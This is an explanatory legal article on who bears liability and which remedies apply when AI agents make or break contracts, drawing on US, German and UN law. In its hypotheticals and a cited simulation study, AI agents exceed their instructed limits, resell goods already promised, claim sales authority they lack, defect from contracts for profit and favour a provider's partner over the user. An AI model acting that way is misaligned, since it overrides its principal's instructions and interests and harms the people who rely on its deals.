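# Remedies when an AI agent breaks an agreement it negotiated for its principal

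## The contract, the breach and the available remedies

In commerce, an AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that negotiates, agrees to or performs deals without a person approving each step. A household might use one to buy groceries, and a company might use one to bargain with suppliers over price, quantity and delivery dates. Mastercard and Visa have released platforms that let such agents pay on a consumer's behalf, according to an overview by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Some of the resulting deals are mistaken, and others are not performed. A court may then have to decide who is responsible and whether the disappointed side gets money, its deposit back, or the goods themselves.

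Courts and legislatures developed contract rules for promises between people, long before AI agents existed. Applying those rules to an AI agent takes an extra step that lawyers call attribution, which means treating the agent's output as the act of a particular person.

### The parties and their relationships

The principal is the person or company for whom the agent acts. The counterparty is the other side of the agreement, and it may deal in person or through an agent of its own. The provider is the company that supplies the agent to the principal, usually on standard terms. The agent is not a party, because software is not a legal entity. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Stern and Greenwood, explains that software therefore cannot enter its own agreements or carry liability, although US law lets people form contracts through it.

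The principal and the counterparty have a contract for the goods or services. Breach, meaning a failure to perform a binding contract without a legal excuse, normally refers to this contract. The principal and the provider have a separate contract for the supply of the software. The provider and the counterparty usually have no contract with each other, so the counterparty needs another legal ground to sue the provider. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, a non-binding proposal for European consumer law, likewise has separate rules for the supply of the assistant, the contracts people make through it, and the supplier's liability to third parties.

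The provider's position is not fully settled. Stern and Greenwood think that when a provider runs the AI agent as a service for its customer, a court might find that the provider is itself the customer's agent in the legal sense. The provider would then owe the customer a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the customer's best interests, which is among the strictest duties in private law. To decide, the court would look at how the customer set up the software and at the terms the customer accepted.

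*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The software finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the software's provider has an arrangement with that seller. The user's contract with the seller is valid, so any complaint would be against the provider, though the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

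Riedl and Desai also point out that a human agent who is told to spend at most $100 but spends $150 without authority can end up paying the $50 difference. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the principal, the provider or the counterparty has to bear any such loss.

### A sale of chairs

Suppose a furniture seller's AI agent deals with a buyer's AI agent over 1,000 chairs, and the market price of similar chairs on the delivery date is $55 each. The dealings can go wrong in several ways.

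In the resold deal, the agents agree on $40 a chair, or $40,000 in all, and the buyer pays a deposit of $5,000. Both companies are content with the price. The seller's agent then sells the chairs to someone else for $60 each.

In the $4 deal, the seller's agent mistakenly offers the chairs at $4 each, and the buyer's agent accepts. The order comes to $4,000, an absurdly low price for a thousand chairs.

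In the $34 deal, the seller has privately instructed its agent never to sell below $38, but the agent agrees to $34. The buyer does not know about this limit, and the price looks ordinary to them.

### Unwanted deals and broken deals

The $4 and $34 deals went wrong when they were made, because the software committed the seller to something the seller never wanted. The resold deal was a good bargain for both sides until the seller's agent failed to keep it. These two kinds of failure raise different legal questions and tend to have different victims, though people often describe both as "the AI got it wrong".

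Unwanted deals are more familiar than broken ones. Riedl and Desai call the general difficulty the errant tool problem, and their cases include a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study in which agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum about 10% of the time. The evidence on broken deals is mostly experimental. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a simulated supply business frequently violated their contracts for extra profit, even when the contracts were easy to keep. Researchers call such a violation defection. Outside a simulation, the same conduct would be a breach only if there were a binding contract.

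With an unwanted deal, the dispute is about whether the principal is bound. That depends partly on authority, the power to bind the principal. Authority is actual if the principal gave it, and apparent if the principal's own conduct led the counterparty to believe the agent had it. It also depends on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which one side's error about the terms can undo a contract if the other side knew of the error. With a broken deal, the contract's existence need not be in dispute. In the resold deal, the question is what the buyer can recover.

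An unwanted deal is easy to confuse with a broken one because the first can become the second. Suppose the seller discovers the $34 sale and refuses to ship. If a court later finds that the contract bound the seller, the refusal was a breach, and a human committed it. The seller in the resold deal may make a similar protest, that it never told its agent to sell the chairs twice, but it did want to make the original promise and is objecting to how that promise was broken. The incentives also differ. The $34 sale loses money, so the seller has good reason to disown it, whereas the second sale at $60 brings in more than the first, and a seller might be happy to keep it.

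### What a court can order

In the United States, the usual starting point is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. It does not bind courts, but they often cite it. Its passages on remedies, which Open Casebook's *Remedies* reproduces with the official comments, sort money awards by the interest they protect.

Expectation damages put the injured party where performance would have put it. The Restatement's measure is

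expectation damages = loss in value of the other side's performance + other losses from the breach − costs the injured party avoided by not having to perform.

Reliance damages put the injured party back where it stood before the contract by reimbursing what it spent or lost in relying on the promise. Restitution makes the other side return a benefit the injured party gave it. One of the Restatement's illustrations shows how much these remedies can differ. A builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work will cost $90,000. The owner then backs out without having paid anything.

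| When the owner backs out | Expectation | Reliance | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the builder has spent anything | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| After the builder has spent $60,000, with nothing to salvage | $70,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The $70,000 is the full price less the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend. The restitution figure assumes the half-finished building is worth $40,000 to the owner. Reliance damages are usually lower than expectation damages because they leave out lost profit, and restitution is usually lower still because some of the builder's spending may not have benefited the owner.

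The official comments tie expectation to what performance would actually have been worth when it was due. In another illustration, a landowner hires a driller to sink an exploratory oil well on neighbouring land. Both believe that a strike would add $1,000,000 to the value of the landowner's property. The driller refuses to drill, and other exploration then shows that there is no oil, so the landowner's expectation interest is zero. For the same reason, the relevant market price in the chair sale is the $55 on the delivery date, whatever either company hoped for when the agents made their deal. Courts also refuse damages for losses that the other side could not have foreseen, that the injured party cannot prove with reasonable certainty, or that the injured party could have avoided by finding a substitute.

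None of these measures is aimed at the seller's profit from the second sale. Restitution can reach the deposit because the buyer conferred that benefit, but the $60 a chair came from a stranger. *The Disgorgement Interest in Contract Law*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that contract law should protect, and already does protect, a fourth interest that the Restatement's list omits: the promisee's interest in making the promisor give up a gain that the breach made possible.

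Rescission means undoing the contract, with each side returning what it received. Lawyers use the word, or related ones, for two situations with different consequences. A party may avoid a contract because of a defect in how it came about, such as a mistake. The agreement is then no longer enforceable, and the other side is generally left with restitution. A party may also end a sound contract because the other side has broken it, and in that case it can often claim damages as well. For example, the section headed *Buyer's Remedies in General* in New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute on sales of goods that nearly every US state has adopted, lets a buyer whose seller fails to deliver cancel, recover whatever it has paid, and still claim damages, either after buying substitute goods (which the Code calls "cover") or for the non-delivery itself.

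German law also lets a buyer terminate and claim damages, but the buyer must normally first give the seller a second chance to perform. According to Wolfgang Wurmnest's chapter in Zekoll and Wagner's *Introduction to German Law* (2019), after termination the parties simultaneously return what they received and account for any use they have had, so a buyer who gives back a defective car gets the price less a sum for the kilometres driven.

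Specific performance is a court order to do what was promised. In common law countries it is the exception, and the New York statute allows it to buyers only "in a proper case". In Germany it is formally the general rule, and a creditor can demand performance for as long as it is possible. In practice, according to Wurmnest, German creditors mostly sue for damages. A buyer who can get the goods elsewhere has little reason to sue a reluctant seller for performance. If somebody else could do the promised act, the court enforces its order by having a substitute do it and charging the debtor, so the debtor again pays money instead of performing.

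### Whether fault matters

Under the common law, a principal generally owes damages when its AI agent breaks a contract, even if the principal did its best to prevent the breach. According to the Restatement, "Contract liability is strict liability." *In (Partial) Defense of Strict Liability in Contract* (Scott, 2009) explains that a promisor who fails to perform is liable however much care it took, and that the promisee's claim does not shrink because the promisee neglected to protect itself before the breach. A seller who tested its software for months is therefore as liable as one who did not test it at all.

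Scott goes further and argues that courts pay little attention to fault even where doctrine invites them to. When repairing defective work would cost far more than the repair is worth, a court may limit the award to the value of the repair, unless the breach was "willful". In 29 cases where courts faced that choice, Scott found 19 in which the promisor could apparently have avoided the excess cost by taking sensible precautions. Only one court treated the breach as willful and awarded the full cost of repair. These cases are good evidence that American judges are slow to punish carelessness in contract, but weaker evidence of how they would treat software that breaks a promise because a better offer came along, since the disputes resemble those over a builder who fits the wrong pipes.

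Strict liability also applies only if the contract stands. Scott accepts that fault has a role in fraud, excuse and mistake, and the rule on unilateral mistake depends in part on whether the other side had reason to know of the error. What the buyer or the buyer's agent knew may therefore matter a good deal in the $4 deal, but the seller's care is no defence in the deal where the seller resold.

Many civil law systems, the codified systems found in countries such as Germany and France, start from fault instead. The German Civil Code makes a party liable for intention and negligence. It presumes fault, but a party in breach may escape damages by proving that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently. This is hard to prove, because the party is judged against what a competent member of its trade would have done. A party that has given a guarantee, or has taken on the risk of procuring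 the goods, faces stricter liability. French law distinguishes a promise of a result, such as a finished building, from a promise of best efforts, such as medical treatment. Only *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, excuses failure to deliver a promised result.

Grundmann (2009), in *The Fault Principle as the Chameleon of Contract Law*, considers the usual contrast between strict liability in common law and fault in civil law exaggerated, and for an ordinary sale of goods that seems right. In German law, fault matters for damages, but a buyer can still end the contract and recover the deposit from a blameless seller. The United Nations convention on international sales, which covers many cross-border sales between businesses, imposes strict liability with a narrow excuse for obstacles beyond a party's control.

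Software may widen the gap again. Under German law, a seller is liable for the fault of a person it uses to perform the contract, even if it chose and supervised that person well. It is not, in principle, liable for the fault of the manufacturer that made the goods. An AI agent does the work of an employee, but it is not a person, and another company built it. A careful seller would want a German court to treat the agent like the manufacturer, while the buyer of the resold chairs would want it treated like an employee.

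## Agency law and whether software can bind its user

Agency law developed to settle when deals made by employees and brokers bind the merchants they represent. In the United States the standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. Lawyers disagree about whether software can be the agent in such a relationship.

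### How a human agent binds a principal

Suppose first that a human salesperson agrees to sell the 1,000 chairs at $34 each, against the seller's private instruction never to go below $38.

A court would start with actual authority. Agents have it when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. Authority to sell chairs normally includes authority to do the ordinary things that selling involves, such as agreeing on a delivery date. But an express limit overrides this implied authority. The salesperson knew about the $38 floor, so they had no actual authority to sell at $34.

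The court would then consider apparent authority. The buyer must have reasonably believed, because of something the seller said or did, that the salesperson had authority. Giving someone the title of sales manager and sending them out to meet customers is usually enough. A limit that the buyer had no way of knowing about makes no difference. Salespeople cannot give themselves apparent authority by claiming to have it. Here the seller put the salesperson in charge of sales and the price looked ordinary, so the contract binds the seller at $34.

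Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can adopt the deal afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it has the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, for instance by keeping the buyer's money after learning how the sale came about. It must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, and it is not normally bound if it ratified without knowing important facts. The buyer may withdraw before the principal ratifies, and ratification fails if circumstances have changed so much by then that holding the buyer to the deal would be unfair.

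If the principal is not bound and does not ratify the contract, the buyer can seek damages from the agent personally. Anyone who makes a contract on another's behalf impliedly promises the other side that they have the power to do so. If that promise is false, they owe damages that include the benefit the other side expected from performance. Agents are not liable under this implied warranty of authority if they disclaimed it or if the other side knew they lacked authority. If the chairs are worth $55 on the delivery date, a buyer who cannot have them at $34 loses $21 a chair, so the salesperson would owe $21,000 for 1,000 chairs.

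### Tool or agent

The Restatement leaves software out of this scheme. According to an official comment quoted in Kolt (2026), *Governing AI Agents*, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view software is a tool, so an offer it produces for a seller is the seller's own, just like a letter the seller typed, and there is no separate agent whose authority needs examining.

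Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology changes. Kolt also points out that the comment relies on a single article from 2000 and omits earlier scholarship that took the opposite view.

The rival view applies agency rules to software as if it were a human agent. In 1997 John Fischer argued that when a business uses a computer the way it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer added in 2018 that agency law already expects agents to exercise discretion and sometimes to do the opposite of what they were told. That description fits an AI agent that bargains over price better than it fits a simple tool such as a typewriter.

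Critics doubt that agency law can be applied to software. Anthony Bellia thought that a relationship in which a bot had actual authority would be unrecognisable as agency. His view is understandable because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and the agent must consent to the role. A court could look at the seller's instructions to the software, but it would then be interpreting the seller's settings rather than anyone's beliefs. Shawn Bayern objects on more practical grounds that agency law adds new ambiguities to cases that courts could resolve without it.

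Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggested a compromise in which the case for agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful at just that point. Principals are not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so users would have the best defence when the software behaves most erratically. Agency law also presumes that the agent can bear responsibility when the principal does not, which software cannot do. This is easy to overlook when arguing from how lifelike the software has become.

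### The $34 deal under each view

In the original $34 deal, the seller's AI agent does the bargaining, and under both views the seller must deliver the chairs or pay about $21,000. On the tool view, $34 was the seller's own price, and a private intention to charge more does not change the offer. On the agency view, the software lacked actual authority, but the seller had put it forward to negotiate chair sales, and nothing about the price would have warned the buyer.

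The views come apart when the facts change.

| Change to the $34 deal | Software as a tool | Software as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's published terms require a manager's approval below $38 | The seller has made two conflicting statements, which a court must reconcile | No apparent authority, so no contract unless the seller ratifies |
| The seller installed the software only to forecast demand, but it emails a new customer, claims to handle sales and agrees to $34 | The contract binds the seller unless another doctrine, such as mistake, releases it | No contract unless the seller ratifies |
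| The same forecasting software makes the sale, and the market price then falls to $30 | The buyer must pay $34 | The seller may try to ratify, and the buyer may withdraw first |

The difference is clearest with the forecasting software. Under agency law, the software's own claim cannot create apparent authority, and the customer has nothing else to rely on. Under the tool view, there is no separate agent, so the claim is the seller's. A court that applied agency law might still find for the customer if the message came from the seller's official sales address, because the seller would then have helped create the impression of authority.

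In the last row, agency law gives the seller something like a free option. It can disown the sale if chairs rise to $55 and adopt it if they fall to $30. The buyer can limit this option by withdrawing, but only if the buyer knows that the software had no authority, and a buyer who has dealt with a plausible sales agent has little reason to ask about its authority.

### Claims that disappear without a human agent

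An AI agent cannot be sued, owe duties or promise that it has authority. Under the agency view, the customer of the forecasting software therefore loses the contract with the seller and has nobody else to sue. A human who had sent the same email would owe the customer $21,000.

The seller also loses claims when software replaces a human salesperson. If a salesperson had sold the chairs at $34, the seller could sue for disobeying the $38 floor, a shortfall of $4 a chair, or $4,000 in total. It could also recover any secret commission the buyer had paid the salesperson to agree. If software made the sale, the seller's only possible claim is under its contract with the provider, unless a court accepts Stern and Greenwood's suggestion that a provider may itself be its customer's agent in law.

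These losses are smaller in practice than in theory. Companies rarely sue their salespeople, and few salespeople could pay $21,000 if sued, though an insured broker could. Still, the missing warranty is a good reason to prefer the tool view in dealings between strangers, or at least to interpret apparent authority generously when the "agent" is a program, since the user, not the counterparty, chose the software and set its limits.

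### Agency law as a source of ideas

Some scholars draw on agency law without asking courts to apply it to software. Kolt uses it, along with the economic theory of delegation, to describe what can go wrong. The agent may have information that its user lacks, misjudge how much discretion it has, serve someone else's interests, or pass the task on to another agent. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for such problems with people, which are pay, supervision and penalties, would work for AI agents. It is unclear how anyone would impose a fine or social disapproval on an AI agent, and a supervisor may be unable to oversee software that works very fast and for reasons that are hard to interpret. Kolt concludes that the law should allocate liability among those who design, operate and use the agents.

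Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to computer science for ways to avoid them. They insist that AI agents are software, and worry that speaking of software as a human representative helps people who want to claim it has human-level intelligence or even consciousness. In one of their examples, a business owner gives control of sales to software that has done well at marketing, and it sells the product for half its value.

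Their answer relies largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The chair seller's order system could reject any order below $38, whatever price the AI agent had agreed to. It could also mark the first buyer's 1,000 chairs as reserved, which would have prevented their resale at $60. Such controls are more dependable than instructions, which the AI agent might ignore. But the system checks the price only when it receives an order, and the AI agent may already have accepted $34 by email. Rejecting the order would then put the seller in breach of a contract it had already made.

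Desai and Riedl also propose that developers train AI agents to show the loyalty that a human agent owes, since computer science currently has no equivalent of that duty. Such training might give users better agents, but it would not give them anyone to sue when an agent is disloyal, as a legal duty does. Kolt's proposals on liability are meant to make up for that.

Neither article therefore claims that software can have authority in the legal sense, although Kolt calls AI agents "actors" and Desai and Riedl do not. A buyer or seller who wants a court to apply agency rules directly would get more help from Fischer and Scherer. Businesses sometimes make the question moot by accepting what their software did. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured the wrong prices that the company's software had quoted to customers, which in agency terms would be ratification. Others dispute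 liability and lose, as Air Canada did over a promise its chatbot had made.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court lent support to the tool view in a case about computer access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because Amazon had not authorised its access, regardless of what Amazon's customers had permitted. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue one of first impression, meaning that no earlier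 decision had settled it.

To win under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Act applies to "whoever" gains access, and that the judges interpreted that word to mean a person. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

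That left Perplexity or the user as the one accessing Amazon's site. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges followed a Supreme Court decision that equates access with entering a system, and concluded that the user enters Amazon's site with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly.

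Amazon had argued that the Assistant does far more than a passive browser and that Perplexity itself compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred to compare it to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. The judges did not choose between the two comparisons. Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18 (FindLaw, 2026). On September 10 the court rejected its latest attempt, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

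Amazon's case against Perplexity is weak authority on contracts. The judges confined their holding to access under the computer statutes, on the facts before them, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort. They relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution, a concern that a dispute over the price of chairs doesn't raise. The location of the software also mattered, so the result might differ for an agent that browses from its provider's servers.

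The ruling suggests that contract claims would be brought against users. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. If the user is the one visiting the site, a user who has accepted terms that prohibit AI agents may be in breach as soon as the agent reaches it. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, worries about that potential liability. He also thinks that courts may look more closely at how providers help users, and that a provider who crosses some still undefined line could become the legally relevant actor. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software, in Goldman's interpretation, ticket brokers had operated themselves.

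### When the software breaks a valid promise

Whether the AI agent had authority matters less to the buyer once both sides accept that there is a contract. In the resold deal, the seller wanted to sell 1,000 chairs at $40, and its AI agent promised that. If the AI agent is a tool, the later resale at $60 was the seller's own act. If it is an agent in the legal sense, the seller still owed the chairs to the first buyer, and it is no defence that whoever handled the stock disobeyed. The seller is in breach either way, because contract liability at common law is strict.

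Authority does matter to the second sale. If the software had apparent authority to make it, the seller has two valid contracts for the same chairs and must break one or buy more chairs. If the software had no authority at all, the seller can refuse the second customer and deliver to the first, as long as the chairs are still in the warehouse. A seller that learns the facts and keeps the $60,000 has ratified the second sale, so it can hardly tell the first buyer that the software lacked authority.

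Under section 280 of the German Civil Code, a debtor, here the seller, owes no damages for a breach if it proves that it was not at fault. Section 278 makes the debtor answer for the people it uses to perform. If an AI agent falls outside section 278, a seller that chose, instructed and monitored its software with care may have a complete defence to damages.

For ordinary machines, the prevailing view favours the debtor. Hacker's *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) gives the example of a cleaning company whose previously faultless vacuum cleaner explodes and destroys a customer's vase. On this view, the company is liable only if it was careless in selecting, using or maintaining the machine. Otherwise the customer has to pursue the manufacturer. A minority of scholars would apply section 278 by analogy even to undetectable failures of simple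 machines.

Hacker then replaces the cleaner with a robot that navigates by neural network. The robot mistakes a table with a tree-shaped stand for a real tree further away, bumps into the table and breaks a €500 vase. Nobody could have foreseen this error. Hacker would apply section 278 by analogy, reasoning that the company has delegated decisions to the robot as it would to a cleaner. Whether the analogy applies depends on the degree of autonomy. It covers software that adapts to new situations and rarely or never needs human correction, but not a robot that follows fixed rules or one that a person must constantly supervise. If a person must constantly supervise the robot, the company answers for that person. If a robot explodes because of bad soldering, the manufacturer remains responsible, even if the robot is fully autonomous.

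An AI agent that sells chairs without a person approving each step would probably meet this test. Hacker's main justification is economic. The company cannot fully control the robot, but it can usually control it better than the customer can, and liability gives it a reason to test the system and adjust its behavior. Hacker is less convinced by the simpler argument that whoever profits from automation should pay for its accidents, because customers also benefit from lower prices.

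Lohmann and Preßler, in *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter* (2021), reach a similar result with a different argument. They concede that section 278 cannot apply directly, since "persons" in the Code have legal capacity and software has none. But they argue that unless the section applies by analogy, a promise to perform becomes only a promise to organise performance carefully. German tort law gives employers roughly that defence of having taken care, but the legislature deliberately withheld it in contract. The creditor neither chose the helper nor can control it, whether it is a person or a program.

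Critics such as Stefan Klingbeil reply that section 278 attributes fault, and software cannot be at fault. Lohmann and Preßler answer that a human helper is not strictly at fault either, because the contractual duty rests on the debtor alone. Courts have traditionally imagined the debtor in the helper's place and asked whether the debtor would have been to blame. That test works when a blacksmith's journeyman shoes a horse, but not when a hospital operator's surgeons transplant a heart. Lohmann and Preßler would instead compare the helper's conduct with the care the contract promised, and software, like a surgeon, can fall short of that standard.

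Another objection to treating software like a helper is that a court would be granting it a form of legal capacity, which only the legislature should do. But treating a program like a helper for one purpose seems to give it no rights or duties of its own. Lohmann and Preßler point out that a representative who concludes contracts takes part in legal dealings, whereas a helper merely carries out a task, so accepting software as a helper does not settle whether it can have authority to contract. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, a German book on liability for AI, goes further and treats electronic agents as representatives with partial legal capacity.

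The debate may matter little if the chairs are mass-produced. A seller of generic goods has often taken on the risk of procuring them, and a seller that knows its software sold the chairs twice and then ignores the buyer's delivery deadline is itself at fault. The debate matters much more if the chairs are a single antique set. Once the second customer owns them, nobody can replace them, and the first buyer's claim to damages depends on whether the seller is responsible for what its software did.

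## What electronic contracting statutes say about automated deals

Legislatures began writing rules for automated contracts in the 1990s, when companies' computers were already sending each other purchase orders. The drafters wanted the rules to apply to later technology too, so most of the rules cover AI agents as well as website order forms. They deal mainly with whether a contract exists and whom it binds, and some also let a party avoid the effects of a mistake.

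### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

In the United States, the main statute on electronic contracting is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft common legislation, approved it in 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

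The Act calls the software an "electronic agent", which it defines as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review by an individual. The chair seller's AI agent fits this definition because nobody approves each step. The drafters' official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool and adds that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, so the drafters did not have agency law in mind when they used the word "agent". They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise these new abilities. They did not explain what would follow from that, so lawyers can cite the comment on either side of the debate over whether AI agents are legally tools or agents.

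Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. The seller in the $34 deal therefore cannot avoid the contract on the ground that no human at either company saw the price. But section 14 only makes such contracts possible. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the agents' messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and on what terms.

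Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an email or an order, to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved by any means, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. This works well when the parties dispute whether an email really came from the seller's system. It is less helpful if the seller replies that the software belongs to a provider, runs on the provider's servers and did something the seller never wanted, because section 9 has no test for deciding whose tool a program is. Most courts would probably treat the program as the seller's, because the seller put it to work.

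Section 10 covers errors. Suppose a clerk at the buyer's company is chatting with the seller's AI agent and types 10,000 chairs instead of 1,000. If the agent accepts the order without giving the clerk a chance to prevent or correct the error, the clerk can undo it. The clerk must promptly tell the seller about the error, take reasonable steps to return any chairs that have arrived, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms of business, but it can easily avoid the problem by having the agent repeat each order and ask for confirmation.

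This does not help the seller in the $4 deal, where software made the error and software accepted the offer. The seller might argue that if the AI agent is only a tool, its error is the seller's own. The wording of section 10 weighs against this argument, since it covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A separate rule lets a party avoid a garbled message if the other side skipped an agreed checking procedure that would have caught the error, but that rule concerns errors in transmission, and the $4 offer arrived exactly as the AI agent wrote it. For other errors, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and the general law of mistake.

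Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Under its matching rule, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is legally attributable. States can displace its general rules by enacting the uniform Act, so E-SIGN matters most in New York, which has not done so. Because E-SIGN has no counterpart to section 10 of the uniform Act, a New York clerk who ordered 10,000 chairs by accident would have to rely on the law of mistake.

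### The United Nations convention

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial law for states to adopt. Its 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts covers contracts between parties in different countries and excludes purchases for personal or household use. When the commission adopted its newest model law in 2024, the convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had copied its main provisions into domestic law (UNCITRAL, 2025). El Salvador, Iran and Thailand joined in 2025. The United States has not joined (UNCITRAL, 2026).

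Under Article 12, which is close to section 14 of the American Act, a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed each action or the resulting contract.

Article 14 also covers a person's typing errors but differs somewhat from section 10. It expressly gives the right to withdraw to the company for which the person was acting, as well as to the person. They can withdraw only the part of the message that contains the error, so if the clerk had ordered lamps correctly in the same message, that order would stand. The article does not expressly require the buyer to return the goods, but the right is lost if the buyer has received any material benefit from them. The parties can agree to override article 14, which the American rule does not allow.

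### The UNCITRAL Model Law and attribution

Both the American Act and the convention assume that each side runs its own fairly predictable system. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern argues that UNCITRAL's earlier texts fall short when AI acts autonomously, and that the commission's Model Law on Automated Contracting should fill the gap. The commission adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law has no legal force until a state enacts it.

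The Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening, including systems that may respond differently to the same input. A system is still covered if a human supervises it. In the accompanying Guide to Enactment, UNCITRAL explains that the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that software has a will of its own. This approach applies the tool theory to AI.

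Article 7 on attribution has four parts:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does, that procedure applies. It may be in a contract between them or in the rules of a platform they both use.
2. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution.
4. The legal consequences of attribution are a matter for other law.

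The second part is the most likely to matter to strangers. According to the Guide, its purpose is to identify the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself, who benefited from the action, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the practices of the trade or of these two parties. That person need not know what the software was doing at any given moment.

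In the chair sales, nearly every factor supports attributing the AI agent's actions to the seller, which deployed the agent, set the $38 floor and would receive the price. The provider also has some control, since it built the software and may be able to change its behavior overnight, but it doesn't sell the chairs or profit from them. The Guide also notes that the Model Law does not affect any claim a user may have against the provider. Article 7 does not displace agency law, so if an employee of the seller uses the software, agency law determines whether the employee's acts bind the company.

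The answer is less obvious for the forecasting software that emailed a customer and agreed to a sale. Article 7 attributes the sale to whoever uses the system "for that purpose", and nobody was using it to sell, so a literal reading would support not attributing the sale to the seller. But the seller cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected, and nobody else has a stronger link to the email. A court that followed the Guide would probably attribute the sale to the seller.

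### Applying article 8 to the chair sales

Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting lets a party disown some of what its software does. The article is optional, which UNCITRAL shows by printing it in square brackets. Some participants in the drafting thought that existing doctrines such as mistake were enough and that a special rule might interfere with them. Others thought it would be useful in some countries. The critics have a point, because the Model Law otherwise tries to avoid having separate rules for people and machines. Under article 8, a seller has a defence if its software misprices a chair, but if an employee misprices it, the seller has a defence only if the law of mistake provides one.

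The starting point is that a business bears the risk of what its software does. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- **(a)** the party whose software acted could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- **(b)** the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

In the $4 deal, the seller's software offers chairs worth $55 each, so the seller would lose $51,000 against the market price. Condition (a) depends on what the seller could reasonably have expected, given factors such as the type of transaction and trade practices. During the drafting, participants described unexpected actions as those where the party would not have made the contract at all, or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. A price about 93% below the market easily meets that description.

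A better question is whether the seller could have expected this particular kind of action. The buyer might argue that anyone who lets an AI agent set prices should expect an occasional absurd one, but then article 8 would hardly ever apply to AI systems, which are its main concern. A seller whose software had offered chairs at $4 twice the previous month, and who left it running, would find it hard to call a third such offer unexpected.

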